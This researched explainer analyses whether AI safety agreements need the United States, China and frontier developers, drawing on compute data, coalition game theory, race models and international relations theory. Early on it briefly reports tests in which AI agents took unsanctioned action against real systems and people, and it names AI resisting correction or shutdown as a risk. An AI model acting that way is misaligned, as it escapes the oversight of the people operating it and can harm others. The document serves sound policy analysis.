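# Whether international AI safety agreements depend on the major powers and on AI companies

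## The arrangements, the states and the companies in question

International AI safety agreements are arrangements through which states jointly try to reduce the dangers of the most capable AI systems. A handful of companies in the United States and China build most of these systems. Since 2023 governments have pursued such agreements through summits, United Nations bodies, joint statements and bilateral talks. A multilateral arrangement, in the broad sense, is any rule, commitment or body that three or more states share, whether or not it is legally binding. People who work on the subject disagree about how much other states can achieve if the United States or China stays out, and about how much any government can achieve if the companies do not cooperate.

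Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company trains such a model once, at great expense, and the same model then writes text, produces software and operates computers for millions of users. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, some lawmakers define frontier models by the amount of calculation used in training. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its threshold from a Californian law of 2025, which counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold is poorly suited to a frontier that keeps moving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, estimates that training used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-5, a flagship model of August 2025, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max, a large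 model that the Chinese company Alibaba released a month later. Epoch marks both estimates as speculative, but if they are roughly right, both models fall below the Californian threshold.

The risks fall into three broad kinds. People may misuse a model, for instance to design a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. A system may escape control, acting against its operators' instructions and resisting correction or shutdown. And accidents may spread across borders. Loss of control is no longer only hypothetical. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits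 them, so one company's decision can cause harm on another continent.

### Who builds frontier AI

The United States and China are the major powers in this field. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that host no leading frontier developer. France and Canada come closest to being exceptions, since Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but Schwab and colleagues place both companies under the 10^26 line on estimated compute. (Compute is the usual shorthand for the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI, and for the amount of calculation they perform.)

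Model counts give a rough picture of who develops AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Later additions to the underlying database raised the counts to 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea, according to South Korean ministry figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Companies produced more than nine in ten of the models in Stanford's count, and universities on their own produced one. OpenAI produced the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11.

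"Notable" models, though, include some that are influential without being especially powerful. The field is narrower at the frontier. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and every model that has led that index since 2023 came from the United States, although Epoch's table lists Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. The commentator Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database in August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

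Private investment is just as lopsided, with about $286 billion going into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. Brookings, citing the Stanford index, puts the ratio at 23 to one. The Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding, and Quartz (2026) says it significantly understates China's spending because of government guidance funds, which are state-backed investment vehicles. The true ratio is therefore smaller, but nobody has established by how much. American private investment is still growing, and Brookings expects five US companies to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2026.

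Compute is easier to trace than state subsidy, because chips cross borders and customs officers record them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from such records that 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the same data, puts the American share at 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on one Nvidia chip) were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but owning chips does not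 make a company a frontier developer, and most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

The two national industries also differ in structure. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Any arrangement that relies on voluntary participation therefore needs the cooperation of a few American firms and a much larger, less stable group of Chinese ones.

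### How far apart the two countries' best models are

Published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models appear to conflict. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. Other sources suggest the American lead has nearly disappeared. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead of its closest Chinese rival in March 2026. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap at 3 per cent in October, down from about 9 per cent in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after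 DeepSeek gains* (2026).

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 on a well-known set of difficult science questions that both have nearly mastered. On a programming test that CAISI had built itself and never published, so that neither model could have prepared for it, the scores were 44 and 78. To get a single figure, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 stood 460 points above DeepSeek V4 on the resulting scale, so its odds of solving a given task were roughly twelve times as high. CAISI belongs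 to a government with a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

A gap of a few percentage points on a nearly saturated test can thus coexist with a lag of many months, and the lag is more useful to anyone designing an agreement. The lag may recently have grown. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that at the end of November 2026 the best American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months as Washington tightens access to rented chips. The index had changed its method only weeks earlier, in a way that lowered the Chinese models somewhat relative to the American ones, so the size of the current gap is better evidence than its apparent growth. In July, British and American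 government testers also found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models in cyber operations, the field where governments worry most about near-term misuse (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

A lead of several months is real but short compared with the time diplomacy takes. Capability spreads even faster through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. If only American developers accepted a restriction, Chinese developers could plausibly reach the same capability within a year. The timing would depend partly on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs. Many observers suspect Chinese companies of doing this, and several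 of the companies deny it.

### What an arrangement can do

"AI safety agreement" covers at least five different functions, and they ask very different things of the people who take part.

The least demanding arrangement is shared scientific assessment, in which experts from many countries review the evidence and report on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. It obliges nobody to change anything, but it needs facts, many of which the companies hold. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or of the data used to train them, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

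Common standards go a step further, with states agreeing on shared definitions, test methods and documentation. Middle powers have been active in this area, with uneven results. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions they identified in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. A standard can in principle influence foreign developers who sell in the market where it applies. Researchers disagree about how well this works for AI, since a company can sell the same model everywhere and write more detailed documentation only for European customers. Others argue that the European code of practice asks for safety measures in the model itself, and that maintaining a separate model for each market would cost too much.

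Incident reporting requires developers or national agencies to tell others when something has gone wrong, so that other countries are warned. One public database recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but formal reporting duties are patchy. Schwab and colleagues note that rules on near misses are missing, and that there is no mechanism for adding up small related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

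Testing before release means that specialists outside the company examine a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it, which depends on their having access. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on the market. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3 in the days before its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to some of their usual cyber tests. Testers who start after release can warn people about a danger, but preventing the release requires either the company's agreement or a law that compels the company.

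Limits on development, such as caps on the size of training runs, bans on particular capabilities, and pauses, are the most demanding function. A state or company that accepts a limit gives up something its rivals may keep, which is why the measured gap between the two countries matters so much politically. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that perceived threats drive the demand for a bigger lead more than benchmark results do. If she is right, better measurement alone will not bring Washington closer to accepting a limit.

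### What counts as success, and as dependence

An arrangement can succeed in three senses that are easy to confuse. States can adopt it by signing a text or joining a body, its members can comply by doing what they promised, and it can reduce risk by making serious harm less likely or less severe than it would otherwise have been. Adoption is the easiest to observe but the least informative about safety. Compliance can take little effort when members promise nothing new. Reducing risk is the purpose, but it is hard to measure because the worst harms have not happened.

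Dependence also comes in degrees. A government's or company's participation is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, helpful if it makes the outcome more likely or larger, and sufficient if it brings about the outcome no matter who else takes part. Arguments about AI agreements often confuse the three. For example, if a testing regime would work better with China in it, China's participation is helpful, but the regime may still be worth having without it. Whose participation is needed can also depend on what an agreement is meant to do. The United States and China have nearly all frontier training compute between them, so their participation might be sufficient for a cap on the largest training runs. A useful scientific report, however, may not need either government's signature.

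A company's buy-in also differs from compliance that a law compels. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. The US could compel this without Anthropic's support because it had jurisdiction over the company. No middle power has as much jurisdiction over Anthropic.

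Groups of states do form without one of the major powers. The United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories, and China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Suppose, however, that the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study signed a treaty forbidding companies based in their territory to train a model above 10^26 operations without an independent safety test. Every signatory would comply from the first day, because none of them hosts a company that had trained such a model by July 2026. Full adoption and compliance would therefore not change what the developers whose models carry the risk do. A clause covering foreign companies that sell into the signatories' markets could change that, but outside the European Union, Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample that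 places a binding duty on a model's developer to have it evaluated.

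## How much an agreement achieves when some states stay out

Some partial agreements achieve much more than a treaty among states that host no frontier developer. Economists have studied how much partial agreements achieve for decades, mostly in the case of pollution, and a smaller number of researchers have built similar models of AI development.

### Three ways in which separate efforts combine

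A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. A lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good, so every state has a reason to free-ride, or benefit from others' restraint without restraining itself. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the harm from free-riding depends on how contributions combine. Under the summation rule, or total effort, everyone's contributions add up, as with cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Eradicating a disease works this way, because it fails if a single country lets the infection persist. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when one country develops a vaccine that all can use.

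AI-assisted fraud and routine cyberattacks are closest to total-effort problems, since each country that makes its developers tighten safeguards removes part of the harm. Safety research and scientific assessment are closer to best-shot problems. If one laboratory found and published a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every developer could use it, so it would matter little which states had stayed out of the research programme.

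The release of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon follows the weakest-link rule, because once one developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back, however careful other developers are. The same applies to a system that escapes control and copies itself across borders. However, a country whose companies cannot build such systems does not weaken an agreement by staying out, at least until one of those companies catches up.

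Hirshleifer found that states underprovide a weakest-link good less severely than a summation good, and a best-shot good more severely. A state that slackens under the weakest-link rule lowers the level for itself too, whereas under the best-shot rule each state can wait for another to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed these predictions for all three rules in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The finding is mildly encouraging for the worst AI risks, but it offers little help if one state cares much less about the danger than the others do, because the others can't make up for its lack of effort.

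How much an agreement achieves without some states also depends on the kind of cooperation it requires. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats a race for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, and standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from doing the same thing. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that states can solve coordination problems with little enforcement and that prisoner's dilemmas are the hard cases. On that reasoning, a major power that ignores a common format for incident reports may adopt it later for its own convenience, but it has no similar reason to adopt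 a limit on training.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

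In a simple model with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses c = 7 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b = 3. A state that restrained itself alone would end up 4 worse off, so without an agreement none does. If all ten did, each would gain 30, lose 7 and end up 23 better off.

Suppose some of these states sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the signatories as a group. With k signatories, a member that restrains itself loses 7 and the group gains 3k, so restraint is worthwhile for the group only if 3k is at least 7 or, in general, if kb is at least c. Two signatories would gain only 6 for each 7 they lost, so they do nothing. Three gain 9, so they restrain themselves. Each member then nets 9 − 7 = 2, while each of the seven outsiders gains 9 without losing anything.

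No member wants to leave, because the remaining two would no longer find restraint worthwhile, the treaty would lapse, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. No outsider wants to join either, because a fourth member would gain 12 and lose 7, leaving it with 5, which is less than the 9 it already has. The stable agreement therefore has three members, the smallest group for which restraint is worthwhile. Together the ten states gain 69, compared with 230 if everyone took part.

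FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a fuller version of Barrett's model in which states choose how much to do and each further step costs more than the last. With ten countries, three again sign. They triple their efforts, and the world's total net benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would bring it to 200,000, so the agreement captures about 12 per cent of the possible gain. Theorists still treat this result as the baseline. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) summarises the literature's main result as agreements with two or three members, unless something adds to the incentive to join.

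Large agreements do exist, but the same arithmetic suggests that they may achieve little. If the benefit b falls from 3 to 0.75 and the cost stays at 7, restraint pays only when ten states sign. All ten then sign, but each gains only half a unit. Barrett also concludes from richer models that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve most, because large gains require the large efforts that states most want to avoid. He adds that full participation can conceal free-riding if the parties reached consensus by promising very little.

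The figure of two or three depends on the model's assumptions. In the FAO paper, the number of countries in a stable agreement ranges from zero to all of them, depending on the assumed shape of costs and benefits, although many countries sign only when the gap between acting alone and cooperating fully is very small. The model also leaves out time. If states meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, each can punish the others for cheating, and in principle almost any level of cooperation becomes possible. Barrett objects that after a breach the victims often do better by negotiating a new deal than by carrying out the punishment, and a would-be cheat knows this. He shows that when renegotiation is possible and there are three or more players, there may be no treaty that sustains full cooperation.

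The difficulty goes away, though, when there are only two players, and in the FAO model both countries sign. Nearly all frontier training compute is in the United States and China, so a limit on the largest training runs may be closer to a two-player problem than climate change is.

### When some states matter more than others

In models where all countries are identical, an agreement's effect depends only on how many sign. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) let countries differ in how badly pollution hurts them and found that this did not enlarge the stable group of signatories. Differences between states may not change how many sign, but they can change how much the agreement achieves.

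In an invented example, two leading states each have a 10 per cent chance of causing an AI disaster over some period, and signing an agreement would cut this to 2 per cent. Eight other states each have a 0.2 per cent chance, which signing would cut to zero. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀), where each p is one state's chance.

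| Who signs | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.3% |
| The eight smaller states only | 19.0% |
| One leader only | 13.2% |
| One leader and the eight | 11.8% |
| Both leaders only | 5.5% |
| All ten | 4.0% |

If the eight other states sign without the two leaders, the risk falls by 1.3 percentage points. If one leader signs alone, it falls by about seven points, or a third of the total. In this example, the second leader's participation is therefore very helpful but not necessary. The terms of the agreement matter as much as who signs it. If all ten states signed a weaker text under which the leaders each cut their risk only from 10 to 8 per cent, the total risk would be 15.4 per cent, which is higher than if one leader alone had signed the strict version.

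These results depend entirely on the invented inputs. The rows would differ much less if the smaller states could reach the frontier within a year, or if the leaders' developers were already careful. The figures also cover only the risk that each state creates, so they leave out the influence of a small state that supplies a part nobody else can make.

Concentration also encourages restraint, because a large state suffers a larger share of any worldwide harm and so has more reason to prevent it even without a treaty. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) derives a rule for climate change: if states differ only in size and do not cooperate, their average effort as a fraction of the ideal equals the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy. Ten equal states would make 10 per cent of the ideal effort, and two would make half. With the actual distribution of national incomes, the figure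 is about 12 per cent. AI differs from this model because the leading states also expect most of the profit and military advantage, so they have more to lose from holding back.

### Leakage

The table assumes that outsiders carry on as before, but they may do more of the restricted activity if it moves to places the agreement does not cover. This is called leakage. A free-riding state benefits from other states' restraint and, when leakage occurs, also offsets part of it. In AI, leakage could happen if researchers and investors moved abroad, if a company trained its models in a foreign data centre, or if a rival government saw a chance to take the lead.

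If one leader signs and this raises the other's chance of causing a disaster from 10 to 14 per cent, the total risk is 17.1 per cent instead of 13.2. If the other leader's chance rises to about 17.3 per cent, the agreement achieves nothing, and beyond that point it does harm. If both leaders sign and the work moves to the eight smaller states, each of those states' chance of causing a disaster would have to rise from 0.2 to 2.3 per cent, more than elevenfold, before the gain disappeared.

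Leakage from one leader to the other is also likely to be easier than leakage to smaller states, since the rival already has chips, engineers and large companies. Smaller states would have to acquire them first, although that might not take long. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training compute that the NATO members and China have signed, and asks what would push a signatory to withdraw. In his main scenario, an outsider that had been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so he recommends that a state should give four months' notice before it withdraws. That would leave members time to stay ahead of the newcomer, though they might get only about four months' warning.

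### What brings more states in

A minimum participation clause delays a treaty's entry into force until enough states, or particular states, have ratified it. In the ten-state example, if the clause required all ten, a state would get 23 by joining and 0 by staying out, because staying out would stop the treaty from taking effect. But if nine ratified and the tenth refused, the nine could still gain 20 each by going ahead without it, and the tenth would get 27, more than it would as a member. Unless the nine can bind themselves to give up those gains, the tenth has no reason to believe they will. A clause that names particular states gives each of them a veto, which has kept the 1996 nuclear test ban out of force. A minimum participation clause is more attractive for two states that lead in AI, because it assures each that it will not be the only one to slow down.

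Members can also pay outsiders to join. The fourth state in the example would want at least 4 to make up for losing its free ride. Its restraint would bring the other three members 9 in total, so they could pay it and still profit. But with four members, no single member is essential. One of the original three could leave and gain 9, because the remaining three would still find restraint worthwhile. Barrett therefore says that payments on their own hardly change what a self-enforcing treaty can sustain. Nordhaus worries instead about how countries divide the gains. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new division can be undone in the same way.

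Cost may also be an obstacle. *Side payments*, a modelling study that is more hopeful about using payments to build climate clubs, puts them at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes other inducements, such as joint research laboratories and shared access to the benefits of AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which models a treaty between two AI powers, finds that the country that is behind might need to offer concessions to the leader, because the leader gives up a better chance of winning the race. It also finds that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning could rationally join if it rates the danger high enough and the value of victory low enough.

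Trade penalties have the strongest quantitative support. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members commit to a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. When he started with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and included no penalties, that group always dissolved.

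His figures for the United States show the effect of a tariff when the carbon price is $25 a tonne and the other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States would gain $7.0 billion a year by staying out and lose $1.2 billion by joining, so it would be $8.2 billion better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion a year by staying out and gain $35.5 billion by joining, mainly because it could then charge tariffs on the countries still outside. Joining would therefore leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

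Tariffs bring in fewer countries as the club's target carbon price rises. At $12.50 or $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent brings in all or nearly all regions. At $50, the club needs a tariff of about 5 per cent to capture most of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff does not bring everyone in, and with medium tariffs most countries prefer to pay the penalty, because the cost of taking part rises steeply with the target while the cost of exclusion stays the same. An AI agreement would probably have the same limit. The threat of losing a market could persuade a government to accept safety tests, but it is unlikely to persuade one to give up a technology that it expects to decide its military position.

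Nordhaus's results also rest on the generous assumption that outsiders will not retaliate, because countries have rewritten trade law to forbid it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy. Sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, and for AI the harm could be severe. A group of middle powers that cut itself off from American models and cloud services would lose tools that its own companies use every day. Penalties are also weaker when few countries are in the club. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and expects that other states would have a strong incentive to join if the United States and China adopted such a scheme. The United States and China would have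 far less incentive to join a scheme started by middle powers.

### Models of a race to build AI

The coalition models treat restraint as an ordinary cost, but an AI developer that holds back may also fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that fear. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

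A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it would be 80 per cent. Halving e, the enmity between teams, would reduce the two-team risk to zero. But if the two teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. More competitors usually increase the danger. The exception is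 when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking.

A partial agreement can help in this model. If four of five teams merged and the fifth stayed out, leaving two competitors, the risk of disaster would fall from 80 to 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine a team that binds itself to full safety while its rival remains free, but the outcome can be calculated from their assumptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, suppose that one visibly commits itself to full safety (s = 1). If the other chooses safety level s, its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2), its chance of building a safe system times its chance of winning. This is highest when s is about 0.82. The free team then wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. The free team takes more care because it no longer has to skip as many precautions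 to stay ahead. However, the committed team would be tempted to break its promise once its rival had become more careful.

This is the opposite of leakage, and which of the two would occur depends on the model's simplifying assumptions. One is that the race has a single finish line. So far, companies have released one AI model after another, and American developers' lead over Chinese ones has been a matter of months. Another assumption is that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. A government that fears human extinction would consider the disaster worse.

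Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the second assumption. They model two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability across nearly all tasks), and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C may be larger than 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that the rival pauses, that each side would have an even chance of winning if both paused, and that racing would raise a state's chance to 90 per cent if no catastrophe occurs. If the loser gets nothing, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C. The state therefore prefers to pause once C exceeds about 1.8, which means it considers a catastrophe nearly twice as bad as victory is good.

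Four situations are possible in the model, depending on C and on the gap between the two states. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the other does. If neither does, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between is a third situation, in which each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which is what opponents of a one-sided pause have in mind. A joint pause is easier to sustain if the winner's prize is smaller or if there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The model is useful for showing which beliefs would have to change, but it does not measure how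 high governments actually rate C, and the 15 per cent comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

Fear of a disaster may not prevent a race if each side expects the other to go ahead regardless. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a race among any number of developers in which the leader keeps a share 1 − S of the prize and a follower gets S. Moving first is worthwhile once the prize exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the investment and π is the probability that the system is safe. The harm from a disaster is not in the formula because the follower suffers it as much as the leader. Giving the follower a larger share raises the threshold. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, the prize must exceed 2 if the winner keeps everything, and 10 if the follower gets 40 per cent. At an equal split, no prize is large enough. An agreement to share benefits could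 therefore weaken the incentive to race even among parties who have promised no restraint, provided they believe that the winner would honour it.

Treaty members need to check on one another, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of capability increases danger. But inspectors could in principle confirm that a developer has kept to a limit without revealing how good its models are. There are also few leading developers, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* notes that violations are easier to observe when there are few laboratories, although the parties still bear the cost of negotiating and verifying each deal.

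## Whether institutions change what powerful states do

The coalition models show which states would gain by joining an agreement, but not whether joining would change how a powerful state behaves. Scholars of international relations have debated that question for decades, mostly in relation to trade, money and military alliances. They use "institutions" to mean the rules that states negotiate to govern how they cooperate and compete, and the organisations that administer those rules. NATO is an institution in this sense, and a treaty on testing AI models would be too.

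### Realism and relative gains

Realists think institutions have little effect of their own. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of attacking others, no state can be certain what another intends, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He argues that none of these assumptions alone makes a state aggressive, but together they lead states to fear one another and to seek as much power as they can relative to their rivals. The strongest states then write institutions' rules to keep or increase their power. In his account, NATO was an American tool for managing the Soviet threat, and the balance between the two superpowers, not NATO itself, kept Europe stable.

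Mearsheimer accepts that rivals do cooperate. He explains the superpowers' Cold War arms control agreements as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and eased fears of cheating. But he thinks concern about relative gains is a second obstacle to cooperation, alongside fear of cheating. A state with this concern considers both whether a deal makes it better off, which is its absolute gain, and whether its rival gains more, because the rival could turn the difference into military strength.

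Suppose that a deal to share research is worth 3 to one state and 5 to its rival, and that the first state subtracts a fraction r of the rival's gain from its own. The deal is worth 3 − 5r to the first state, which refuses once r exceeds 0.6, even though both would have been better off with the deal. If r is 1 for both states, no deal can satisfy both, because any gain one makes relative to the other is the other's loss. A cap on AI training could fail for this reason even if it applied equally to both countries, because it would let the country that is behind catch up.

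Scholars disagree about how much states care about relative gains. Mearsheimer discusses two arguments about when they care less. The political scientist Robert Powell argued that states worry less about a partner's gains when an attacker would suffer heavy losses in a war. Duncan Snidal argued that they worry less when many states have similar strength, because each can find allies against any state that pulls ahead. Mearsheimer answers that such conditions are rare, and that the superpowers kept competing intensely even when each could destroy the other.

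Snidal also conceded that relative gains can matter a good deal between two states. This complicates the coalition models' hopeful result for two players, since the two leading AI powers are rivals who watch each other closely.

Mearsheimer's evidence comes from relations between allies, where fear of attack should have been weakest. He cites studies of international communications, of trade barriers between the United States and Europe, and of American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. In each case, how the gains were divided mattered more than cheating. The United States worried about Japan's share even though Japan was an ally, so it is unlikely to ignore China's share of the gains from AI.

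### Whether order needs a dominant state

Hegemonic stability theory also puts power first, but it gives the strongest state a more useful role. A hegemon, a state far stronger than the rest, may gain so much from a stable system that it is willing to provide one for everyone. The economist Charles Kindleberger used this idea to explain the Depression of the 1930s, when Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Stephen Krasner applied it to trade. His main hypothesis, according to Middlebury College's reference page *Hegemonic stability theory*, is that a hegemon creates incentives for other states to accept open trade.

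The standard cases come from monetary history. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* reports that specialists credit British dominance for the classical gold standard and American dominance for the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates, which lasted until 1971, and that they blame the lack of a hegemon for the instability between the wars. These are only three periods, and they differed in many ways besides the distribution of power. The theory's popularity also owed something to timing, since American scholars took up the question when their own country's dominance appeared to be fading (Cohen 2008).

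*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates two versions of the theory that its supporters tend to conflate. In the benevolent version, the hegemon provides the benefit and lets others share it. In the coercive version, it makes them contribute. Both versions assume that the other states cannot organise themselves. Snidal's formal models drop that assumption. In them, a hegemon's leadership is only one way for states to achieve cooperation, and a hegemon's decline can leave the states as a group better off, with the benefits divided more fairly.

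The ten-state example shows how a small group can take a hegemon's place. A hegemon in that example would be a state whose own benefit from restraint exceeded its cost of 7. No state met that condition, but three states acting together found restraint worthwhile. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) thought Snidal defended his conclusion poorly, but they reached a similar conclusion with a different model. The theoretical case for small groups is therefore fairly good, provided they include the states whose restraint matters.

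### What institutions can add

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) asked how cooperation could continue once American dominance had weakened. He had already noted in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that lasting sets of international rules look like an anomaly to realists. His approach, known as institutionalism, accepts that states are self-interested and that no higher authority enforces their agreements, but tries to show that such states would still want institutions.

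As Mearsheimer summarises the mechanism, rules bring states together repeatedly, so a state that cheats risks losing future benefits and its reputation for keeping promises. Rules also link issues, so a state cheated on one can retaliate on another. They provide information about who is complying and make each new deal easier to negotiate and monitor.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma, again with invented numbers, shows what information is worth. Two states each get 3 per round while both keep an agreement and 1 per round after it collapses. A state that cheats while the other still complies gets 5. Each state values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. If cheating goes on for m rounds before the victim finds out and leaves for good, complying pays as long as

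3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^m) + δ^m, or δ^m ≥ 0.5.

When δ is 0.9, the agreement holds if the victim finds out about cheating within six rounds, but fails if it takes seven. Inspectors who cut the delay from eight rounds to two would therefore make the agreement hold, without making either state weaker or more trusting.

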